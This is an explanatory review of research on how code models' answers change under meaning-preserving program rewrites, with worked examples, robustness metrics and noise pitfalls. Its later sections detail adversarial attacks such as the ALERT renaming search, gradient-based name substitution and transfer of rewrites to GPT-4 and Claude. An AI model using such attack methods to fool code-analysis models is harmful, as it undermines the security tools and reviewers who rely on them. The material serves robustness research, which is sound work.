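# Do larger models and reasoning training make code models less sensitive to superficial program changes?

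## The question and the concepts it needs

Code models are neural networks that read, write and correct computer programs. Since at least 2020, researchers have documented that a model's answer about a program often changes when someone rewrites the program without changing what it does, for instance by renaming its variables. Researchers disagree about whether this weakness goes away as models grow and as developers train them to reason before answering.

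The function below, in the programming language Python, adds up the even numbers in a list.

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total

f([1, 2, 3, 4])   # returns 6
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, so the condition holds for even numbers only. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, use nearly the same function to illustrate their rewrites. Here it is with new names:

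```python
def f(qz):
    uw = 0
    for k in qz:
        if k % 2 == 0:
            uw += k
        else:
            uw += 0
    return uw
```

With the condition negated and the two branches swapped:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if not (n % 2 == 0):
            total += 0
        else:
            total += n
    return total
```

With a `while` loop that steps through the positions in the list, in place of the `for` loop:

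```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    return total
```

And with dead code, meaning lines that never run:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
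    if 1 == 0:
        total = -1
    return total
```

Every version returns 6 on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Each one skips 1 and 3 and adds 2 and 4. The line that would set the total to -1 has no effect because 1 never equals 0.

Models do stumble over changes this small. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave SemCoder, a model trained to describe what code does as it runs, a short function containing a variable called `arr`. SemCoder predicted the function's output correctly at the first attempt. After they renamed the variable `eAJMfVcq`, it got the output wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had needed one hint on the original, failed on the renamed version even after repeated feedback. (Bad names hamper human readers as well, so some sensitivity to them is not peculiar to machines.)

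### What counts as the same program

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behavior on any input. If the transformation *t* turns program *P* into *t(P)*, then *t(P)(x) = P(x)* for every input *x*. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) cites compilers as proof that code allows this, since they routinely change a program's form while keeping its computational meaning. Prose has no real counterpart, because hardly any paraphrase is exactly equivalent to the original and no machine can certify that one is.

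This makes testing easy, because a tester can check a relation between two outputs instead of checking one output against a known answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, illustrates the idea with the sine function. Since sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) are equal, a program that returns different values for them has a bug, even if nobody knows the right value. Similarly, a model that gives different verdicts on two equivalent programs has made at least one mistake.

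Researchers often establish something weaker than equivalence on every input. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's formal definition requires the rewritten program to agree with the original on a set of test cases. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, run each rewritten program on the benchmark's original input and confirm that the output is unchanged. That is enough when the model has to predict the output for that input, but it would not be enough for a question about the program as a whole. For example, the `while` version above matches the original on lists but crashes on a Python set, which a `for` loop can go through even though it has no numbered positions.

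Faulty rewrites are also common. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 published transformations from four code repositories, applied them to C and C++ functions and inspected the results by hand. They found that 23 changed what the code did. A model that changes its answer after one of those rewrites may be right, so results from studies that didn't check their rewrites deserve less weight.

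### Families of rewrites

Asgari and colleagues counted 121 distinct transformations in the studies they reviewed. Four families cover most of what matters here.

Renaming is the most common change, and 86.5% of the reviewed studies use some form of it. It leaves the program's structure unchanged, but much of its effect depends on the new name. Some researchers use neutral placeholders such as `var0`, and others use random letters. Spiess and colleagues draw names from 50 popular Python projects, favoring the frequent ones, so that each name looks ordinary but is unrelated to its role in the program. Such a name might suggest a purpose the variable doesn't have, whereas a placeholder only removes information.

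Structural rewrites alter control flow or expressions, such as by swapping branches, exchanging loop types, or turning `a > b` into `b < a`. Changes to control flow appear in 58% of the reviewed studies.

Inert code is inserted code that cannot affect the program's result, such as an unused variable or a branch whose condition is never true. Of the reviewed studies, 64.5% insert dead code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a stress test for code models, even adds functions that would call themselves forever if they were run, but nothing in the program calls them.

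Misleading text contradicts the code in plain English. In the running example, it could be a comment above the loop claiming that the function multiplies the odd numbers. Lam and colleagues use false comments, false messages inside print statements, and plausible but wrong hints about the output. The print statements change what appears on the screen, but not what the function returns. Older work seldom used misleading text. Fewer than a tenth of the studies in the review changed comments at all, mostly by deleting, moving or scrambling them. This family needs separate treatment because a model can fail on it for a different reason. It may follow the program correctly and still rely too much on the comment.

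Rewrites can also be combined. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) describes the general case, in which *k* transformations are applied in sequence and an adversary searches for the sequence that hurts the model most. A single random rename and the worst of many long sequences both preserve the program's semantics, but the second is a much harder test.

### The tasks

The oldest test bed is classification, in which a model reads a function and assigns it a label. The Devign dataset, for example, holds 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, each marked vulnerable or not. CodeBERT, an early and much-studied code model, reaches 62% accuracy on the Devign test set, according to a comparison that Hort and colleagues compiled. Always answering "non-vulnerable" would score about 54%, because that is the share of functions in the dataset with that label. Much of what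 such a model has learned may therefore be loose correlations between a function's text and its label, which a superficial rewrite can easily disturb.

In output prediction, a model has to say what a program returns on a given input without running it. Each question has one correct answer that a computer can check, which is why most of the recent evidence comes from this task. Two datasets are the most widely used.

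*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) uses machine-written code for its test. Code Llama 34B, a model with 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), generated about 102,000 Python functions using common string, list and dictionary operations. Gu and colleagues removed those with heavy arithmetic, imports or random behavior, then sampled 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. A good programmer should be able to solve each in about a minute without notes. GPT-4 got 63% right when it had to answer immediately and 81%, the best result, when prompted to write out the intermediate steps first. By 2026, Spiess and colleagues had measured 99% for GPT-5.2 on the unmodified programs. Gu and colleagues also estimated that the choice of these 800 functions adds noise of around 1.5 percentage points to each model's score, and usually less to a comparison of two results on the same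 functions, so a drop of a point or two may be noise.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests. Its execution part started from about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to the site LeetCode. Filtering left 479 samples from 85 problems. The programs are more complex than CRUXEval's, and their function names usually reveal their purpose, such as `minPossibleSum`, while every CRUXEval function is called `f`. Renaming therefore removes more information from LiveCodeBench.

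Jain and colleagues recorded a release date for each problem to guard against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's programs or answers in a model's training data. The dates help only if testers keep switching to newer problems. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that models released at the end of 2025 may have trained on a dataset published in 2024. Contamination complicates every test of sensitivity, because rewriting a memorized program also makes it unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy can then drop because the model no longer recalls the answer, and this can be mistaken for confusion about the code.

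When a model judges code, it decides whether a program is correct, secure or faithful to a specification. Tracing the program correctly on one input is not enough, because a fault may appear only on some unusual input. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), for example, systems as recent as Claude Opus 5 analyze rewritten code for security flaws.

Repairing a repository is the largest task. The model receives a real bug report and a project's full codebase, must find the relevant files, and edits them until the project's tests pass. The reports usually come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection drawn from open-source Python projects. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) rewrites the surrounding codebase into an equivalent form and tests whether the repair still succeeds.

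### The models

The first neural networks in this literature each learned a single task from scratch. One of them, code2vec, predicts a Java method's name from its body. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) gave it a comparison method as input, and it correctly predicted `compareTo`. When they renamed one variable from `other` to `var0`, it predicted `getCount`.

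Pretrained encoders followed. These models have roughly 100 to 200 million parameters and learn from large amounts of code by filling in hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune them for one task by training them further on labeled examples. CodeBERT is the standard example. The related model GraphCodeBERT also receives information about how values flow between variables (*When Names Disappear*, 2025).

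Generative code models such as Code Llama and StarCoder learn to predict the next piece of text, so they can write whole programs. They come in several sizes, which lets researchers compare models within a family. Instruction-tuned models are generative models trained further on requests and good responses. This training can improve one skill without improving another. WizardCoder, which started from Code Llama 34B, raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but Gu and colleagues found it no better than Code Llama at predicting outputs.

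Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Another is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate steps that a stronger model has written. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write before answering and can go down to zero.

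Reasoning training can greatly improve plain accuracy. Spiess and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B predicts 37% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, and 68% after distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Comparing the same model before and after training helps isolate the effect of reasoning training, since unrelated models differ in many other ways. Higher accuracy does not by itself mean lower sensitivity, because a model could solve far more of the original programs and still fail on many of them after a superficial rewrite.

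Agents, the newest kind of system, are models inside a scaffold, the software that lets them read files, run commands and edit code. An agent can run a program instead of predicting what it does, which avoids some of the difficulty. But it also has to search a large codebase, where familiar names may matter more than in a ten-line function.

### Three possible answers

The sensitivity could fade away, persist at a lower level, or appear only with harder rewrites. Here, *d(m, k)* is the accuracy that model *m* loses when a tester applies *k* rewrites to each program, however the tester expresses that loss.

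If sensitivity fades, *d* shrinks toward zero for every *k* as models within a family get larger, and shrinks again when a model receives reasoning training. This should hold on several tasks and on programs the model cannot have memorized. Lam and colleagues lean toward this view, concluding from tests of 17 models that larger and newer ones are substantially more robust.

If the sensitivity persists at a lower level, *d* falls at first and then stops falling. The best available models' performance would still drop by more than noise can explain, even after one ordinary rename or loop exchange. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska expect the problem to last, and their argument is stronger than extrapolating a trend. They hold that scaling and more training code cannot fix it, because nothing in a language model enforces the formal meaning of programs. A large model or a reasoning model with a drop near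 zero across many kinds of rewrites would be strong evidence against their view.

If the weakness moves, *d(m, 1)* reaches zero while *d(m, k)* stays large for long sequences of rewrites, and each stronger model needs a longer sequence before it fails. Misleading text and bigger codebases can also make the test harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that coding agents solve fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks once the repositories are rewritten. That result fits a moving weakness and a persistent one equally well, unless the same models perform steadily on short rewritten functions.

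## How to compare sensitivity between weak and strong models

Suppose rewriting the programs in a benchmark lowers model A's accuracy from 40% to 36% and model B's from 98% to 94%. Each model now gives four more wrong answers per hundred programs. Whether the two are equally sensitive depends on how we express the loss, and common measures rank them differently.

### Five measures

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on *N* original programs and *b* its accuracy on their rewritten versions. *L* is the number of programs the model gets right in original form and wrong after the rewrite. If the tester makes several rewrites of each program, *S* is the number of programs for which the model gets every rewrite right.

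| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | *a* − *b* | 4 | 4 |
| Relative drop | (*a* − *b*) / *a* | 10% | 4.1% |
| Change in odds | [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)] | 1.19 | 3.13 |
| Flip rate | *L* / *N* | 4% to 40% | 4% to 6% |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 1 − *S* / *N* | 64% or more | 6% or more |

The drop in points matters most to people who use the model, because it measures how many more mistakes the model makes. The relative drop, which *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) calls relative degradation, is the share of a model's correct answers that it loses. By that measure, A looks more than twice as sensitive as B.

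Neither measure reflects how rarely B failed on the originals. B's error rate tripled, from 2% to 6%, while A's rose only from 60% to 64%. The change in odds accounts for both errors and successes. B's odds of a correct answer fell from 49 to 1 on the originals to about 16 to 1 on the rewrites, so B looks far more brittle than A by this measure.

Odds are worth comparing when models differ widely in ability. Test designers often assume that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Under that assumption, a rewrite that makes every program harder by the same amount divides every model's odds by the same factor. If we also treat all programs as equally hard, which they aren't, a rewrite that lowered A from 40% to 36% would lower B only from 98% to about 97.6%. One that lowered B from 98% to 94% would lower A from 40% to below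 18%. A drop that shrinks from four points to less than half a point as models improve is therefore compatible with no change in sensitivity.

Some evidence for the log-odds scale comes from image recognition. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) plotted classifiers' accuracy on a new test set against their accuracy on the original one. The points lay closer to a straight line on the log-odds scale than on a linear one, with an R² of 0.998 against 0.981 for the CIFAR-10 images. Code models may behave differently. Near 100% accuracy, the odds are unstable because they depend on a handful of errors, and at 100% they are infinite.

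The flip rate has to be calculated from individual answers, because accuracy shows only the net change. If *G* is the number of programs that the model gets wrong at first and right after the rewrite, the drop in accuracy equals (*L* − *G*) / *N*. A could have lost 4 programs per hundred and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 16. B got only two programs per hundred wrong at first, so it could gain at most two, and its flip rate must lie between 4% and 6%. Definitions of the flip rate vary. *ReCode* (2022), a robustness benchmark for models that write code, and *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) both add *L* and *G*. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts any change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

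Worst-case sensitivity grows with the number of versions of each program tested, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number. If a model gets each of *s* versions right with probability *q*, independently, it fails at least one with probability 1 − *q*^*s*. For ten versions, that is 18% when *q* is 0.98 and 65% when *q* is 0.90. Real errors cluster on hard programs, so the growth is usually slower. Spiess and colleagues found such clustering in GPT-5 Nano, although they varied each program's inputs rather than its code. The model predicted 96.6% of the outputs correctly and got all ten right for 83% of the programs, compared with the 71% expected if errors were independent.

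In real data too, the choice of measure can determine whether a larger model looks more or less robust. In one of *ReCode*'s tests, models complete half-written functions from the 164 HumanEval problems, and the testers rewrite the code they provide. The 2-billion-parameter version of the model CodeGen solved 40.2% of the problems with the original code, and 11.0% when it had to succeed on every rewrite. The 16-billion version solved 54.9% and 15.9%. The larger model has higher worst-case accuracy, so it looks more robust by that measure. The relative drop is almost the same, at 73% for the small model and 71% for the large one. But the larger model looks less robust by the drop in percentage points (39 versus 29) and by the factor by which its odds of success fall (6.5 versus 5.5).

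### Noise between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. If it solves the item with probability *p*, it fails a rerun with probability 1 − *p*, even when the program is unchanged.

Suppose a weak model, A, solves each program with probability 0.4, and a strong model, B, with probability 0.98. If each model ran the same unmodified benchmark twice, A would succeed on the first run and fail on the second for about 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the programs, and B for about 2%. Among the programs each model solved the first time, A would fail 60% on the second run and B 2%. A tester who mistook these failures for the effect of a rewrite would conclude that B is less sensitive to superficial changes, when the whole difference comes from its higher accuracy. Real models vary less between runs because they solve some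 programs every time and others never, but only repeated runs can show how much less.

Turning off randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave different answers to identical requests even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls fixed random seeds and low temperatures (settings that reduce randomness) brittle fixes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise and recommends sampling several answers instead.

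The better remedy is to run the original programs repeatedly, measure how often the answers flip, and subtract that from the flip rate after the rewrite. Suppose the rewrite lowers A's probability of success from 0.4 to 0.36 and B's from 0.98 to 0.94. A's flip rate is then 0.4 × 0.64 = 25.6% and B's is 0.98 × 0.06 = 5.9%, which makes A look more than four times as brittle. But rerunning the original programs would give flip rates of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% for A and 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.0% for B from noise alone, so the rewrite adds only 1.6 points for A and 3.9 for B.

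Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with medical questions. They sampled ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each altered one from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all at the same temperature. On one task, swapping the patient's gender changed both models' answers by almost exactly the same amount. But the larger model's answers varied less than half as much when the same prompt was rerun, so the change was statistically significant only for the larger model.

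A second useful baseline is a harmless edit of similar size. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap, but it also changed 14.1% after a paraphrase of a single sentence. For code, this baseline matters when a researcher attributes changed answers to a particular kind of edit. For example, to show that a false comment misleads a model, a researcher would compare its effect with that of a true comment of the same length.

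Selecting programs by their results can also make noise look like a drop in accuracy. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fix bugs from Java projects. They prompted each model ten times with each of two versions of a bug, the original and a rewrite, then kept only the bugs that the model had fixed at least once in original form. That filter favors bugs on which the model got lucky. StarCoder2, the weakest model, averaged a 13.9% success rate on its 36 remaining bugs, and 6.1% after the rewrite. If its true chance of fixing each of these bugs was 7.5%, the filter alone would raise the original score to about 13.9%, and most of the drop would appear even if the rewrite had no effect. The filter matters much less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 77% on the bugs it could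 fix. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after a review, also scores only the items that a tool first got right. A tester can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to select programs and another to measure the original score.

To judge whether a drop could be chance, testers should compare the two answers to each program instead of comparing two overall scores. McNemar's test, which Spiess and colleagues use, does this with the flips in each direction. If the rewrite makes no difference on average, losses and gains should be about equally common, so the test computes

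(*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*)

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. On 800 programs, a four-point drop means that *L* exceeds *G* by 32. B made only 16 errors on the originals, so *G* is at most 16 and the result is at least 16, far above the threshold. If A lost 160 programs and gained 128, its result would be 3.6, just short. The same drop can thus be significant for a strong model and not for a weak one, so significance is a poor guide to which model is more sensitive.

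Pairing answers by problem and averaging over repeated runs work best together. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a model at 50% accuracy must differ from another by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model tested on two versions of each program, and it matters especially for coding agents, whose results also vary from run to run.

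### Five more traps

Very high accuracy can hide sensitivity. In the example above, a rewrite that lowered A's accuracy by four points would lower B's by less than half a point, or about three programs out of 800, which a tester could easily attribute to noise. A near-zero drop on an easy benchmark can't show whether the strong model is unaffected by rewrites or as sensitive as the weak one. Testing on harder programs, where the strong model makes a fair number of mistakes, would help distinguish these cases.

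Accuracy near chance causes the opposite problem, because it has little room to fall. On the Devign vulnerability dataset, where always answering "non-vulnerable" scores 54%, a fall from 62% to 58% is a relative drop of only 6.5%, but it removes half of the model's advantage over that constant answer. Hort and colleagues found that rewrites, some of which altered only whitespace or comments, changed 49% of the predictions of two classifiers trained on Devign, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When predictions are that unstable, the test can't distinguish a mild rewrite from a severe one.

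Contamination inflates a model's score on the original programs but may not affect its score on the rewrites. Suppose a model can solve a share *q* of the programs without memorization and has memorized the answers to a share *m*, which it recalls only when the code looks familiar. Its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)*q* on the originals and *q* on the rewrites, so it drops by *m*(1 − *q*) even if its ability to solve programs doesn't depend on how the code is written. With *q* at 70% and *m* at 20%, the drop is six percentage points. Larger models tend to memorize more, so contamination can make them look more sensitive than they are.

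De Koning and colleagues found signs of memorization. All seven models did significantly worse on rewritten bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection, with average drops from 4 points for GPT-4o to 16 for Llama 3.1. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better after the rewrite, and GPT-4o-mini's drop of 8.7 points was not significant. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on the few newer bugs these models could fix, 37 for Claude and 17 and 15 for the two GPT models. Those bugs may also be contaminated, since they date from shortly before the models' training cutoffs. Stronger evidence comes from the four open models, whose drops on Defects4J were largest for the files they predicted best, a sign of familiarity. For three of them, the drop grew again on the least familiar files, which memorization can't explain.

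Some rewrites also make the program harder to trace. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions each program made, meaning the times it checked a loop or a condition as it ran. The running example from the previous section makes eight decisions on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, two for each number. Adding a dead branch such as `if 1 == 0` inside the loop would raise that to twelve. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 59% when a program made at most one decision and 34% when it made more than 27. These were different programs, so other differences may have contributed, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. Still, a model that fails after such a rewrite may have lost track of a longer calculation. Renaming avoids this problem because it adds no steps. Testers can also reverse a rewrite, for instance by removing dead code. If accuracy falls on the shorter program, extra steps can't be the reason.

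Testers also have to decide what to do with programs a rewrite can't apply to, such as a function without a loop when the rewrite exchanges loop types. Of the 16 rewrites that Hort and colleagues kept, only four applied to all 2,732 test functions, and these involved whitespace, comments and dead code. Exchanging loop types worked on 308 functions, about one in nine. If the tester leaves the other functions unchanged in the rewritten set, a rewrite that lowers the score by 18 points on those 308 functions seems to lower it by only 2 overall.

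Counting programs that a rewrite doesn't fit as failures distorts the comparison more. Suppose a rewrite fits 80% of the programs and affects neither model's answers. A strong model would still seem to fall from 98% to 78%, and a weaker one from 40% to 32%. The strong model would look much more sensitive because its score dropped 20 points rather than 8. A counting mistake may also explain the largest drops in one of Spiess and colleagues' tables. It is sounder to compare scores before and after the rewrite only on the programs it changed, and to report how many there were.

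### When the rewrite changes the program

All of these measures assume that the rewritten program still does the same thing as the original. Hort and colleagues checked up to 20 functions for each of 39 published transformations and rejected a transformation if they found an error, which ruled out 23 of them. One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the loop. This is harmless unless a second loop reuses the counter, which is no longer declared there. Another tool, for renaming variables, did not account for functions that contain assembly code.

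None of the 16 transformations that passed came from NatGen, a toolkit from which both *ReCode* and Spiess and colleagues took structural rewrites. This shows that a transformation having been published or reused is weak evidence that it works. It doesn't invalidate those two studies, because both rewrote Python, whereas Hort and colleagues tested C and C++. Spiess and colleagues also ran each rewritten program to check its output.

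How much the faults matter for older results depends on how many programs they affected. The figure of 23 out of 39 doesn't show this, because a transformation could fail the check on just one function out of 20. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a transformation is correct, since one that breaks 10% of programs would still pass a check of 20 functions about one time in eight.

Faulty rewrites can also bias the comparison between weak and strong models. If 4% of the rewritten programs have a new correct answer but the tester still uses the old one, B would lose nearly four points by reading the code correctly, while A would lose fewer than two because it was already wrong about most of those programs. The effect is probably smaller in vulnerability detection, because a broken loop counter often doesn't change the correct label. Faulty rewrites could fully explain a drop of a few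 points, but probably not the large drops in the older studies.

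## Attacks on small pretrained encoders

Research on this weakness began with small models. Between 2019 and 2023, a typical study took a classifier with at most a few hundred million parameters and searched for a superficial rewrite of a program that would make it fail. These models are now far behind the state of the art, so their failure rates provide little direct evidence about current systems, but they are a baseline for judging whether the weakness has faded.

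### A renaming attack step by step

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, built an attack called ALERT that changes only the names of local variables. One of their examples is a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A classifier built on CodeBERT labels this function correctly. After ALERT renames the variable `buffer` to `queue`, the classifier gets it wrong.

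The attacker can submit programs to the classifier and see its label and its confidence, but not the network's internals. ALERT first ranks the variables by how much the classifier relies on them. It replaces one occurrence of a name with an "unknown" marker and records how far confidence in the correct label falls. If *M(c)* is that confidence for program *c*, and *c*₋ᵢ is the program with occurrence *i* hidden, a variable's importance is the sum over all its occurrences:

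importance = Σᵢ [*M(c)* − *M(c*₋ᵢ*)*]

The variable `buffer` occurs twice. If hiding the first occurrence lowered confidence from 0.70 to 0.65, and hiding the second lowered it from 0.70 to 0.60, the variable's importance would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A name that has little effect in any one place can still rank high if it appears often.

ALERT then generates substitutes by hiding the original name and having CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT fill the gap with names that fit the surrounding code. It keeps the 30 names whose representations in the encoder are most similar to that of the original. Four programmers rated the naturalness of the results at about 4 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2 for an earlier attack that drew names at random.

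ALERT then searches for a set of names that changes the model's label. It tries every substitute for the most important variable and stops if one changes the label. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowered the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next variable.

This greedy search can miss combinations, because two new names may do little separately but flip the answer together. Trying every combination is impractical, since five variables with 30 substitutes each, plus the original names, allow more than 28 million versions (31⁵). So when the greedy search fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm. It starts from versions that each change one variable, repeatedly mixes two versions or changes a name at random, and keeps the versions that lower the model's confidence the most.

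Yang and colleagues attacked both encoders on three tasks: vulnerability prediction on the Devign functions, clone detection, and authorship attribution. In clone detection, the classifier decides whether two Java methods do the same thing. In authorship attribution, it decides which of 70 programming-contest entrants wrote a Python file.

| Task | CodeBERT: accuracy | CodeBERT: attack success | GraphCodeBERT: accuracy | GraphCodeBERT: attack success |
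|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 63.8% | 53.6% | 63.7% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection | 97.0% | 27.8% | 97.4% | 8.0% |
| Authorship attribution | 90.4% | 35.8% | 89.5% | 61.5% |

The success rate is a form of worst-case sensitivity. It is the share of programs the classifier initially got right for which ALERT found at least one version that the classifier got wrong.

The highest rates come from vulnerability prediction, the task with the weakest classifiers. ALERT would cut CodeBERT's accuracy on this task from 64% to about 30% and GraphCodeBERT's to about 15%, both far worse than guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because ALERT picks the most damaging of many versions of each function. Even before the attack, these classifiers scored less than ten points higher than they would have by always answering "non-vulnerable".

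Authorship attribution has a different problem because programmers have naming habits, which make variable names legitimate evidence of who wrote the code. Renaming variables removes some of that evidence without changing what the program does, so a wrong answer afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is wrong about what the program does. Clone detection is the fairest of the three tests because the correct answer depends only on what the two methods do. Attacks on clone detection also have the lowest success rates.

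Neither CodeBERT nor GraphCodeBERT is consistently more robust. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) suggests that renaming attacks work better on GraphCodeBERT because it receives variable names as an explicit extra input. This explanation fits the results on two of the tasks, but on clone detection GraphCodeBERT was much harder to fool than CodeBERT.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on programs that ALERT had rewritten. The retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT classifiers correctly labeled 88% and 92%, respectively, of the programs that had fooled the old ones. This is limited evidence that retraining fixes the problem, because ALERT had chosen those programs to exploit the old classifiers, and a new search against the retrained ones might find other names that fool them.

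### Why searched rewrites do more damage than random ones

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, compared searched and random rewrites directly. Their attack has access to the network's internals. In training, a gradient shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce its error. The attack instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes a gradient for the input, which shows which new variable name is likely to increase the error most. In one example, code2vec recognized a sorting method with 98.5% confidence. After the attack renamed `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted the name `contains` for the method with 99.97% confidence.

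The attacks were tested on code2vec and two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which represent a program as a graph of linked parts. The graph networks had to choose the right variable to fill a blank in the code. Random and searched attacks had the same number of tries, and the results included only programs that the model got right before the attack.

| Model and edit | Random names: attack success | Searched names: attack success |
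|---|---|---|
| code2vec, rename one variable | 66% | 94% |
| code2vec, add one unused variable | 45% | 78% |
| GGNN, rename one variable | 4% | 42% |
| GNN-FiLM, rename one variable | 4% | 16% |

With about 350 million parameters, code2vec was by far the largest of the three models and the easiest to fool. But it chose among roughly 200,000 method names, while the graph networks chose among two to five variables, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

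Rabin and colleagues applied six preset rewrites to Java methods, one place at a time, without searching for the most damaging changes. They gave renamed variables neutral names such as `var0`. On average, code2vec lost 23% of its correct predictions and the related model code2seq lost 20%. GGNN, which also predicted method names here, lost less than 5%. The rewrites changed between 26% and 73% of all predictions, but those figures include changes from one wrong name to another.

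Searched rewrites fool models much more often than random ones, partly because an attacker who tests more versions of a program is more likely to find one that works. Searching also selects better candidates than random choice does. Yefet and colleagues showed this most clearly, because they gave both of their attacks the same number of tries. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they gave an older attack, MHM, the same substitute names as ALERT. MHM picks names at random and uses the classifier's confidence to decide which changes to keep. It fooled CodeBERT on 36% of the vulnerability examples, compared with 49% for ALERT's greedy search alone and 54% for the full ALERT attack.

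*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* shows how the gap between random and searched changes depends on what the attacker can choose. It reports results for two models that predict method names, code2seq and a simpler network called seq2seq. Their F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the words in the predicted name match those in the real one, started at 41.4 and 37.8. Renaming a parameter at random lowered both scores by 0.3 points, while a name found by search lowered them by 4.7 and 3.0. Inserting a print statement with random text lowered them by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and searched text lowered them by 10.2 and 6.1. Unrolling a `while` loop leaves no name or text to choose, and the random and searched versions lowered F1 by the same amount, at most 0.4 points.

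A success rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) compared five attacks in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* and found that the most successful usually queried the model most often. Attacks also improved over time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the earlier attack ALERT fooled CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT 44% of the time on average across vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution. GraphCodeAttack, a later attack, averaged 84% on the same encoders and tasks, according to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024).

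### Do attacks on small models carry over to large ones?

Searching for a damaging rewrite on a large model takes a lot of compute, and companies usually keep their models' internals private. An attacker might find the rewrite on a small model and reuse it against the large one. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that such rewrites transferred, even between models trained on the same data, such as their two graph networks.

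In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion for large models. They started from 1,000 Python functions that a seq2seq network with 48 million parameters had named correctly. They then attacked that network by altering up to five places in each function, for example by renaming variables or adding print statements and dead code. Five larger models had to pick the name of each function from a list of 500.

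| Model | Accuracy on original functions | Failures after the rewrite, among functions first named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq (the attacked model) | 100% (by selection) | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 9.0% | 53.3% |

Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on the Code Llama figure. The model tended to write long explanations instead of a name, and its failure rate is based on only 90 functions. The other four large models failed less often than the small one. GPT-4 did best but still lost a fifth of its correct answers.

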